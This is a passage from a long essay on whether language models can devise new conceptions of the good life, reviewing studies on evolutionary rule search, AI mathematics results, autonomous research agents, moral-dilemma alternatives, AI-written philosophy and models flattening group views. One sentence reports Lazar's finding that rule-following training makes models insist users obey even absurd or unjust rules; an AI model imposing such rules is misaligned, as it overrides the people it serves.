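The model could accept one of the six conclusions, keep the principles that exclude the other five, and ask what a good life would have to be like for that conclusion to be tolerable. If the repugnant conclusion is true, for example, perhaps an ordinary grey day is worth much more than people suppose. The model could also give up an assumption that the whole ranking relies on. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), which encodes the repugnant conclusion for a theorem-proving program, mentions the proposal to drop transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Many philosophers find that too radical.

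These packages rank populations. One way to translate them to a single life is to replace "people" with "days". A life of 30,000 days (82 years) at 100 units of wellbeing a day contains 3 million units. A dull life at one unit a day overtakes it after 3 million days, or about 8,200 years. Anyone who only adds up wellbeing over time must prefer the dull life if it lasts long enough. Someone who rejects that conclusion might hold that no number of dull days makes up for a great one, or that a life's shape matters as well as its contents. Arrhenius's proof does not automatically carry over from people to days, so each translated package would need checking again.

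Computers can search for such conflicts systematically. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, studied how someone who can rank single outcomes should rank sets of outcomes when she does not know which one she will get. They took 20 principles from the literature and had a program check about a million combinations for contradictions. It found 84 impossibility theorems, including one showing that a set of principles economists had published as consistent in 2000 was inconsistent. All 84 are minimal, meaning that removing any one principle leaves the others consistent, at least for the number of outcomes checked.

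A consistent set of principles can still offer little guidance. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), a paper on how a planner should combine people's preferences, drops each of its axioms in turn to see what the others allow. Without one axiom, a planner who is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies the rest. Without another, any weighted sum of people's utilities with positive weights satisfies the remaining axioms. Total indifference is no use as a guide to life, and a weighted sum gives little guidance until someone defends the weights.

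### Generating and selecting

A search by score begins with some candidates and a way to score them. A model alters the candidates, a program keeps the better ones, and the cycle repeats. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, did this with rules of conduct, which are closer to a theory of right action than to a conception of the good. Six AI agents gathered materials for building projects on a small grid for 40 turns, and every ten turns the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least. Over 30 rounds, a language model rewrote the agents' rules to raise the score

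$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is the share of the building work completed, $V$ the share of agents still alive and $C$ the frequency of aggression. The best rules scored 0.556. Rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in one attempt scored 0.332.

The winning rules had agents deposit their materials at once, and the agents almost stopped talking to each other. Social actions made up 0.9% of what they did, compared with 62.2% under wordier rules. This is interesting as a result about efficient building but worthless as one about how to live, because conversation earned no points. The researchers had already decided what mattered when they chose the score's three terms and their weights, and the search found a good means to that end. Someone who wanted to score conceptions of the good in the same way would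 already need a conception of the good to choose the terms and weights.

Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, found another weakness when they used the same kind of search on a game in which players pay tokens into a shared pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The evolved rules required players to contribute everything and punish those who did not, and they did better than the rules that agents wrote for themselves by discussion and voting. When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, the evolved rules still forced players to contribute and went from best to worst. The agents who wrote their own rules never proposed punishment in 30 runs, but it was not a new idea, since economists have known for decades that it sustains cooperation.

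Repeated selection may contribute little to the results of an evolutionary search. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that drawing independent samples can often match such a search with a fraction of the tokens. A score can also reward difference directly. *Creative Priming* (2026) suggests discarding every response that is too close to a reference set or too low in quality, then measuring how widely the remaining responses differ. That prevents a search from settling on one safe answer, but someone or something must still judge quality. Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed on its podcast the danger that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. This danger is especially great in a search for views no one holds, since a good one might well seem weird at first.

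### Whether models only recombine

Sceptics often argue that none of this can produce a new idea, because a program trained to predict the next token can at best recombine what people have already thought. Goedecke, a blogger, describes this argument and rejects it. It proves little as it stands, because a model gives every possible token some probability and so could in principle produce any text. The sceptic has to mean either that some ideas are too improbable ever to turn up, or that new texts made from old parts contain no new ideas.

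The blog post *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* makes the claim about old parts more precise by borrowing a term from linear algebra. The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling and adding them. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a flat plane that does not include (0, 0, 1). According to the post, neural networks can master recombination within the span of existing ideas, but only people, or living things more generally, can add an idea that widens it.

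Whether that is true depends on what counts as one idea. If each word counts, the claim excludes nothing, since even Kant's philosophy is a combination of German words. If only basic concepts such as pleasure, duty or the self count, the claim is more interesting, but it also applies to people. David Hume thought that human imagination only rearranges materials supplied by experience, as when we join gold and a mountain to imagine a golden mountain. Eigenism takes the idea that identity comes in degrees from Derek Parfit, its measure of shared information from information theory, and its way of dividing credit from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, and if that makes it only a recombination, then so is most philosophy.

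The comparison with vectors is also misleading. Adding vectors in a plane always gives another vector in that plane, but familiar ideas can be combined to leave the system they came from. Denying one of Euclid's axioms, for example, leaves Euclid's geometry, even though negation was already a familiar idea. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) treats blending as more than joining known parts, because it involves abstraction and elaboration that emerges during the process. In the example of the person who finishes an earlier generation's work, the three answers were old but the reason connecting them was an addition, so a model that supplies such a reason has done more than recombine.

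Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, defend a stronger version. They grant that AI agents can combine and explore ideas, and even prove new theorems from established premises. But they argue that agents cannot form original premises from sensed experience or change the dimensions along which their training examples vary. AI systems' recent proofs of famous conjectures don't refute this, because a proof starts from agreed axioms. A conception of the good has no agreed axioms, so the objection matters more here. However, it rests mainly on the observation that a language model samples from a probability distribution over human language, and Franceschelli and Musolesi allow that fine-tuning might push a model away from that distribution. They also concede that testing for this kind of creativity may be impossible.

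The sceptics are right that a model's materials come from what people have written. That probably rules out a good that nobody has ever described, but not a new ranking of familiar goods. Wide reading even helps a model find such a ranking because, as *Creative Priming* points out, the more a model has absorbed, the more likely it is that what is new to the model is also new to humanity.

### Ideas from something that has not lived

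Some philosophers think a model's lack of a life could be an advantage. Rawls sought impartiality by asking people to imagine choosing principles of justice without knowing their class, race, talents or conception of the good. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might instead approach impartiality by taking in descriptions of very many lives without living any of them. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere" and offers it as a hypothesis to test. A model that seems fair might be impartial, but it might also be averaging its training data, repeating the views of educated institutions, or using a manner learned in post-training. One proposed test uses invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, to check whether a model's judgments depend on the facts about who is worse off or only on associations with familiar names.

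A model that averages people's views could accidentally produce one that no one holds. Suppose half of a population rates the value of solitude at 0 out of 10 and the other half rates it at 10. The average is 5, which nobody believes and neither side's reasons support. Neuman makes the related point that one moderate answer can hide several incompatible clusters of opinion.

Others think models lack something essential. Noichl argued that models could map philosophy but were unlikely to produce original philosophy worth reading, partly because staged debates between AI agents produced mostly stale ideas. Those tests used 2024 models such as GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about today's models. A few weeks after writing the essay, Noichl gave the draft to a newer model, which detected that a question in it about European countries beginning with Q had no answer, but Noichl did not change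 the conclusion.

Laas, in the Estonian radio commentary *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, makes an argument that would be harder to answer by improving the models. Laas argues that if ChatGPT writes that the meaning of life is pleasure, the sentence comes from patterns in its training data, whereas if Epicurus writes it, it comes from the experience of a creature much like the reader, which gives the reader some hope that living by it will work. Laas also doubts that a model could found a new school of philosophy, and contrasts this with Louis Vervoort's expectation that models will do more and more of the work of building coherent theories. Chiodo (2026), in *What AI philosophers lack*, likewise argues that AI cannot replace human philosophers because it lacks their "aesthetic existences" and the ability to make sense of things that comes with them.

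Laas is right that a life lived by a view is evidence for it, but no one has that evidence for an untried view, whether a person or a model thought of it. Plato had not lived like the guardians he described, who would own no property and raise their children in common. Lived experience is also a source of new premises, and this does put a model at a disadvantage, because it learns about an experience only after someone has had it and written it down.

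The philosopher David Enoch has proposed using AI to generate moral hypotheses, a role that avoids much of this objection. People can check a hypothesis without trusting its source, just as they could check a proof that appeared in spilled paint. They could test a machine-generated conception of the good against their own experience and reject it if it fails.

The questionnaire's 4.4 trillion combinations are too many hypotheses for people to review. At one second each, one person would need about 139,000 years to get through them. A useful generator would therefore have to rank the promising ones near the top, which takes some of the judgment that people were supposed to provide.

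## What models have produced so far in science, ethics and philosophy

Few researchers have asked models for whole conceptions of the good and had experts assess the results, so most of the evidence about what models can invent comes from other tasks, mainly in mathematics and machine-learning research. Those tasks are the least like developing a conception of the good. Inventing a third way out of a moral dilemma is more similar, and writing original philosophy is the most similar, though models have only recently begun to do that in public.

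### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that the average result took about three hours of computing. The company had already made a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Models can therefore find many things that no person had found.

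Models can more easily produce defensible new ideas in mathematics, because a developer can run a model many times and use a proof-checking program to discard the failures. No such check exists for the ethical claim that a family's life goes only as well as that of its least knowledgeable member. A contradiction or factual error could refute that claim, but finding no such errors would not show that it is true.

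The manuscripts were also very hard to read. Weinberg quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who compared the writing to the work of someone on psychedelics and said it was impossible to read without help from an AI, but still thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Bad prose is a bigger problem for a conception of the good than for a correct proof, which someone can eventually check line by line. Readers who can't follow the reasons for a conception of the good have only a list of ends.

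### Research by autonomous agents

Models have a weaker record on new ideas in research that has no proof checker, which is most research. In December 2026, Times Higher Education reported on a study of 936 AI agents by more than 40 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere. People chose broad themes, such as the post-training of language models. Over 12 weeks, the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, criticised each other's work in 229 chat rooms they had set up, and published 936 studies.

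In a blind comparison, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour, clarity, reproducible detail and matching claims to evidence, but lower for novelty and significance. The researchers judged that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Without human direction, the agents tended to settle on small open models and minor variations of existing benchmarks.

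If the one-in-five rate holds for all 936 studies, the agents introduced something new in about 190 of them in three months. One defensible conception of the good that no one yet holds would be enough, so a low rate would be acceptable if the successes were easy to identify. They were hard to identify in this study, even though the experiments could be rerun. Reviewers who had only the text missed flaws that someone found by running the code with the data. A conception of the good has no code to run, so its reviewers always have only the text. Language models also produced at least some of the novelty ratings by reading the manuscripts, and such ratings are not very reliable.

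In a smaller experiment, reported in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose the question as well as the method. Two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed the five finished papers twice. Both gave high marks for correctness (averages of 4.4 and 3.8) and lower ones for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Muse Wonder would have rejected all five papers for a conference's main track.

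People also produce plenty of dull research like this. The equivalent in ethics would be an essay that argues carefully for an obvious conclusion, such as that a balanced life is better than an unbalanced one.

### Proposals compared with what people did next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether models would propose the research that people went on to do. They had agents built on six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of computing research up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

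A language model summarised every paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a model judge looked at the five most similar proposals and checked each heading for agreement. Many papers share a type of contribution but few share a research plan, so Zhong and colleagues gave heading $i$ the weight

$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

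where $p_i$ is the fraction of human papers that agree on that heading with at least one similar human paper. If half of them do, the weight is 1. If only one in 32 does, the weight is 5, so agreement on something unusual counts for much more. The final score is the weighted share of the human papers' headings that some proposal matched.

Human papers matched each other at a rate of 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The models' proposals matched human papers at a rate of roughly 2%, on average 18% of the human level. They matched much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

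This measure counts every proposal that matches no human paper as a miss, but those are the proposals that anyone looking for new ideas would want, so a low score is not obviously bad. Zhong and colleagues saw this problem and had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The experts rated the proposals with no human counterpart lowest. That is discouraging for the search for views no one holds, because it suggests that when a model produces an idea no person has proposed, the usual reason is that the idea is weak. However, experts can share their field's blind spots, and a field may reject a good idea for years.

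Changing the setup made the models' proposals more varied but improved little else. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose its own topics in machine learning systems, its proposals scored 17% for variety of ideas, against 85% for the human papers. Assigning topics and letting the agents read each other's earlier proposals raised this to 53%, but the match with human ideas rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%. Results from populations up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. Several of the models were small, so a frontier model might do better, although the newer models tested matched fewer human ideas than the older ones.

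The experts also thought that the models' proposals fell furthest behind in their chances of success and least behind in presentation. Zhong and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding by Si and colleagues, in which experts first rated models' research ideas above people's, but the lead narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out. A conception of the good takes much of a person's life to carry out, rather than the months a research idea takes, so a view that only looks good on paper could keep its reputation for a long time.

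### Third options in moral dilemmas

All of these tasks concern facts or methods. The closest large experiment on values is *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can propose a decent option that a dilemma leaves out. Its dataset, MoralAltDataset, contains 307 dilemmas, each with two original options. GPT-5 wrote 156 of them from film synopses, which the researchers chose because they thought films contain richer conflicts than the usual textbook cases. The other 151 come from an existing collection about AI systems in risky situations, and GPT-5 expanded their options.

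Each dilemma also has two added options, a compromise and a reframed option, each at most about 25 words long. The compromise keeps at least one main aim from each side and includes a concrete rule for trading them off. The reframed option changes the conflict by bringing in a new moral principle, someone the original options ignored, or a different time span or institution. Suppose a woman must either take a job abroad or stay to look after her father. A compromise would be to go for a year and come back if he can no longer live alone. A reframed option would be to ask her father what he wants, since neither original option gives him a say.

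Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered its output. To compare authors on equal terms, Choi and colleagues also had 13 models write both kinds of option for the 164 dilemmas that people had covered. This produced

$$164 \times 2 \times 13 = 4{,}264$$

machine-written options. The quality tests used a sample of 100 cases and three of the models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B.

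All three models did better than the human writers overall. In head-to-head comparisons, the human compromises won 29.3% of the time on average, and the models' compromises won 57% to 58%. Two expert evaluators also used checklists to score the options from 0 to 100. The reframed options are more relevant here because writing them takes more than finding a midpoint between two positions.

| Reframed options | Human writers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
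|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral novelty (expert score) | 66.5 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Changes the frame (expert score) | 60.0 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Fits the scenario (expert score) | 76.0 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Others would cooperate (expert score) | 67.0 | 77.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Win rate for feasibility (%) | 43.0 | 43.8 | 59.3 | 33.8 |
| Win rate overall (%) | 23.7 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 |

GPT-5 led the human writers by 24.5 points on moral novelty and 30 points on changing the frame, but by only 3.5 points on fitting the scenario. It was level with them in head-to-head comparisons on feasibility. Qwen's reframed options beat the human ones overall but lost to them on feasibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most practical of the three models and the least likely to change the frame. No model came first on both practicality and changing the frame, and Choi and colleagues emphasise that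 the boldest options were not the ones most likely to work.

Three philosophy specialists wrote further checklists for duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and applied them to 80 cases. GPT-5 scored 92.6, 85.0 and 89.1 on the three, while the human writers scored between 72 and 77. These scores are decent evidence that a model can write proposals that informed people find ethically acceptable, but poor evidence about whether it can produce new conceptions of the good. A proposal that satisfies three established theories at once is unlikely to challenge any of them, and a new view might fail all three checklists and still be defensible.

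The human writers are also an undemanding standard, since they were educated people doing an annotation job. A moral philosopher who spent an afternoon on a single dilemma might do much better.

"Moral novelty" is also a weaker standard here than it would be in a history of ethics. A principle counts as new if the original options did not contain it, so asking the father what he wants would qualify, even though the idea is already familiar. A principle can therefore qualify without being historically new in Boden's sense, and nobody checked whether any were.

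The task also concerns what to do and leaves open what is good. Two sisters could both accept the year abroad even though one ranks work above family but feels guilty, while the other ranks family first but needs the money. A good compromise lets people agree on an action despite such differences, but a conception of the good has to give a ranking, and the sisters would disagree about it.

### What people and models chose

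Choi and colleagues then had people and models choose among all four options. Five people judged each dilemma, giving 1,535 responses, and 15 models judged the same dilemmas. The researchers shuffled the options, used five wordings of the question for the models, and counted the majority choice for each dilemma.

Compromises were the most popular choice among people and most of the models. People chose an added option 60.4% of the time when a person had written it and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The 15 models chose one 41.0% of the time when a person had written it and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models somewhat avoided the human-written options and strongly favoured GPT-5's.

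GPT-5's rate rose by 45.1 percentage points, compared with 40.8 for the other proprietary models and 40.6 for the open ones, so most of the gap cannot come from GPT-5 recognising its own work. Models may share a preference for a certain style of writing or kind of solution.

A serious weakness of the comparison, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human and GPT-5 options belong to different dilemmas. The 143 dilemmas that GPT-5 covered may have allowed better solutions. People's choices are some evidence against this, since people faced the same two sets and behaved much the same with both, but the dilemmas could differ in some way that affects only models' choices. The researchers also filtered GPT-5's options for quality, while they kept any human option that was complete. To settle the matter, someone would have to put human and machine options side by side in the same dilemmas.

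It is odd that people chose the third options at nearly equal rates when the human-written ones lost heavily in the head-to-head comparisons, but the two tests measure different things. In the head-to-head test, an evaluator judges which of two third options for the same problem is better made. In the other, a person decides whether to give up the original two options for a third, and how well the third is written may matter less. Readers could easily respond to conceptions of the good in a similar way, admiring one as a piece of writing without being any more willing to live by it.

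The added options also changed which values people and models acted on. Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the chosen options into 16 values, then compared the choices with those made from the original two options alone. In the film dilemmas, people and models all chose options expressing wisdom more often, with increases of 5.8 percentage points for people and 8.4 for GPT-5. The share of choices expressing freedom fell by 0.8 points for people, 7.1 for GPT-5 and 7.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the dilemmas about AI systems, that share rose by 4.5 points for people but only 0.8 for GPT-5.

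When a sensible compromise is available, models seem more willing than people to give up some autonomy for it. If they do the same when they build a conception of the good by reconciling rival goods, they might tend to favour prudent, well-managed lives, whatever goods they started with. The evidence is thin, because a single model did the sorting and the instructions mentioned ethics, feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have favoured compromises.

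The philosopher Seth Lazar, who studies how well models reason about moral cases, thinks in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the ability. That ability is what matters for writing a conception of the good, so his assessment is encouraging.

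Lazar also reports that training models to follow their own rules seems to make them insist that users follow rules too, even absurd or unjust ones. This weakness matters more for developing views no one yet holds than for giving ordinary advice, because a model with this tendency is poorly suited to arguing that most people have their priorities wrong.

### A philosophy article written mostly by Claude

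In August 2026, Daily Nous reported that the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* had knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's model. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. The journal lists Goldstein as the author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments.

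The article is good evidence that a model can, with help, argue for a philosophical claim at roughly the standard of a leading journal. Such arguments supply the last of the four parts of a conception of the good, the reasons for believing it. The article provides little evidence about whether a model can come up with the view, because the thesis was Goldstein's. The journal's editor, Jason Brennan, also described the publication as an experiment, so its acceptance was not a blind test of quality.

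Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. Lazar, one of the journal's associate editors, announced the policy.

Noichl estimates, in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, adds that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Detection software analyzes only the wording, so it cannot distinguish a philosopher who used a model to write up their own idea from one who got the idea from the model.

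A competition organised by Goodsell and Thornley, two philosophers at the National University of Singapore, may soon provide better evidence. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic, provided that an AI generated most of the text. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organisers want to assess AI's philosophical abilities in a way other philosophers can inspect. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The first prize is $3,000, and Forethought is paying. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

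Entrants must also submit a report on how they produced each essay, which should help show how much of the selection a person did. A further $5,000 is available for creative methods. The topic is open, so the winners may not include an essay about the good life, and even a very good essay on it would probably defend one claim. A full conception of the good would also have to cover how that claim fits with everything else worth wanting.

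### No documented solutions yet

Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, said there were still no well-documented cases of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. He mentioned signs of growing interest, including a new study of AI's philosophical skills that Daily Nous had covered two weeks earlier, on 25 September 2026. Strohmaier works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge and is optimistic about combining them, but he agrees with sceptics that models struggle to produce truly innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points.

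The contrast with 337 mathematical results in one release is partly due to the nature of philosophy. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out that professional philosophy has no agreed list of important open questions, so a model's progress can't be measured by how many it has solved. Human philosophers would not score very well on documented solutions either. The standard for what counts as philosophy may also shift. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a small three-year study in which philosophers narrowed what they counted as "genuinely philosophical" thinking as they came to recognise what AI could do.

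Strohmaier is optimistic because AI agents could work on philosophy in large numbers. Questions in one part of philosophy often depend on answers in others. A puzzle in metaphysics, for example, may depend on a point about language or physics. No person can keep track of all these connections, but a large number of agents might. They could translate published theories into formal logic, search for counterexamples and try repairs. He thinks this work needs no more than the modest inventiveness AI has already shown, for example in finding a new algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices.

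His most promising areas are decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence), where a program can check at least some of the results. He does not list conceptions of the good. Where philosophy does not allow a definite conclusion, he expects only that AI will help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium. That would still be useful for conceptions of the good, though more for testing them than for generating them.

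Louis Vervoort, another optimist, also avoids the topic. In the book that Laas discusses, he sets aside the meaning of life and concentrates on smaller problems such as causation and free will. This is a sensible place to start, since a theory of causation has to fit with physics and with everyday judgments about who broke the window. Laas objects that solving problems is only part of philosophy. Socrates unsettled people's conventional beliefs, and Hegel offered another way of understanding the world. Developing a new conception of the good would be at least partly this kind of work, which a count of solved problems would miss.

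There is some reason to expect the record to improve. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), newer and larger models were generally better at judging philosophical arguments than older and smaller ones from the same company. The researchers had worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, but the rankings did not support this. Judging an argument is easier than inventing one, but a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones is unlikely to invent many good ones.

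Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system for philosophy that he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It already uses about two billion tokens a day. It splits a question into tasks for many AI processes, which look up sources, develop arguments and raise objections. It stores each argument's premises separately from the claim about how far they support the conclusion, so that a later process can attack either. It can also send formalised arguments to the proof checker Lean.

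A store of this kind would be well suited to building a conception of the good, because an objection to one ranking can undermine several others. For now, Clay and Ontiveros are applying it to questions about AI research, such as how much authority to give a system that helped design its own tests. Clay wants its output to challenge the best philosophers working on a question, and is asking philosophers to help work out what would make that output a success.

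## How generated views turn into caricatures

A model can start from a promising idea and spoil it in the writing by turning it into a caricature, as popular accounts have done with Epicurus. He thought that pleasure was the only good, but by pleasure he mainly meant freedom from pain and worry, and he recommended plain food, good friends and staying out of politics. In the popular version, an Epicurean is someone who loves luxurious food. This caricature exaggerates the feature that makes Epicurus stand out and drops the qualifications and reasons that made his view worth discussing.

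Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) say in *CoMPosT*, an early study of how models imitate people, that a caricature has to keep its subject recognisable. Thinking that Epicurus recommended constant prayer would therefore be a mistake, not a caricature. A caricature is often also a strawman, a version that is easy to refute, because it leaves out the qualifications that answered objections to the original view.

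The nearest thing to a caricature of a view no one holds is a version weaker than the best one somebody could build from the same starting idea, since there is no original to compare it with. Take again the idea that a family's life goes only as well as that of its least knowledgeable member. In a crude version, only knowledge matters, so the family should pull a clever grandchild out of university to pay for a slower one's tutors. A better version might count only the knowledge a family needs to make decisions together. It could then explain why the least knowledgeable member matters, since a swindler will target whoever knows least. This version may still be false, but it would be harder to refute.

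A critic can show that a generated view falls short by building a stronger version of it. But failing to build one doesn't show that the view is as strong as it could be, because nobody knows what the best version is and the critic may not have tried hard enough. Most of the evidence on how models caricature views therefore comes from views and groups that already exist.

### When a label takes over

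In the study closest to this topic, *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their answers to the PhilPapers survey, which has 100 questions on subjects such as God, free will and capital punishment. They gave seven models each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and asked the models to answer the survey as that philosopher. They coded the answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept".

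The philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers (0.026 to 0.043). On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher. Shi and Haupt conclude that the models produce an artificial consensus where philosophers disagree.

The lower variance is weaker evidence of caricature than it seems. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model always gave its most probable answer, and the models had no information about the philosophers beyond their careers. A sensible person guessing from the same details would also give many philosophers the same answer, because careers do not predict opinions very well.

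A bigger problem is that the models produced disagreement in the wrong places, tying philosophers' views too closely to their specialties. In the full 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' responses, the gap was 68.9 points. Four models also made philosophers of biology an average of 43 points more likely to think that a person is the same over time because of biological continuity, although the survey found no significant link.

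Some stereotypes are accurate. In the survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept theism, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that link well. The sample of 277 contained fewer than five specialists in some areas, so it isn't enough on its own to show that an effect is spurious, and the comparison with the full survey is better evidence.

A model developing a new conception of the good could make the same mistake by expanding a principle, rather than a job title, into a whole outlook. Given the principle that friendship is the highest good, it might generate a view in which work is good because of colleagues, knowledge because it improves conversation, and art because it can be given to friends. People who rank friendship first usually like some things for unrelated reasons, and a believable view needs room for those.

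Models may also misjudge which opinions go together. Among the philosophers, those who think everything is physical tend to be atheists, and their main lines of disagreement cut across subjects. The models grouped their disagreements by topic, with GPT-4o's main dividing line running mostly through questions about the mind. Across all pairs of questions, the models' pattern of correlations had only a weak relation to the human one (0.04 to 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match). But 81% of the possible human answers were missing. If philosophers skipped questions at random, only about

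$$277 \times 0.19 \times 0.19 \approx 10$$

of them would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. Even perfect imitations would have matched it badly.

Other researchers have the same worry about simulations built with better information. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) cites a project that built agents from interviews with Americans. The project's developers acknowledge that such agents can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes combine across the sample. That matters a great deal for a conception of the good, which consists largely of how its parts combine.

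The models in Shi and Haupt's study also did worst on questions where personal conviction counts most. Their typical error was 0.114 on whether other minds exist, a question on which almost all philosophers agree, and 0.485 on immortality. A program that always answered "agnostic" would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The question of how to live is surely closer to immortality than to other minds in how much personal conviction counts.

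Training on real answers only partly fixed the problem. After Shi and Haupt trained a small Llama model on 3,434 examples from the survey, the overall spread of its correlations came closer to the human spread, but the model now gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions.

### Text about people and text by them

A model mostly learns about a group from text that mentions the group by name, and outsiders write much of that text. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested how this affects a model's answers when it speaks for a group. The researchers recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member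 of another group would. The researchers then checked which set the answers from four models resembled more.

When asked what it is like to belong to the group, models playing a White person gave answers closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The count was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see the faces of people at the border, which a sighted person might expect a blind person to mention. The effect disappeared on narrow tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

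Unpopular positions in philosophy have the same problem. Critics have probably written more about egoism than egoists have, and a model trained on both may well pick up the critics' version. When no one holds a view, the model has no adherents' writing to learn from and can only guess, as an outsider, how they would describe it.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models portrayed groups as more uniform than they are. In 100 answers, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five broad categories of opinion. Raising the temperature didn't help much, because at 1.4 the model began to write nonsense while its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. One of the four models had been trained on data with the moralising examples removed, and its answers were also too uniform, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

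When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved somewhat closer to what Black participants had written about themselves. For a new conception of the good, the equivalent might be to ask for a week in the life of one person who lives by it, including their work and family relationships, rather than for a statement of what its followers believe. Describing one person doesn't require knowledge of what followers in general are like.

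All four models date from 2023, but the flattening has persisted in later work. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated respondents kept on average only about 24% of the spread, measured as a standard deviation, of real answers to the World Values Survey. The exception was homosexuality, where they kept up to 70%. The paper attributes this to the models recognising homosexuality as the one live moral controversy in Singapore. If models represent disagreement well only where their training text contains it, they will have trouble predicting how followers of an untried view would come to differ.

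### Measuring exaggeration

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues proposed a way to measure caricature. They asked GPT-4 to write online comments as 15 kinds of people, including conservatives, women and 80-year-olds, on topics ranging from health to overcoming a fear of driving. They also collected two sets of texts for comparison, one written as an unspecified "person" on the same topic and one written as the same kind of person on no particular topic.

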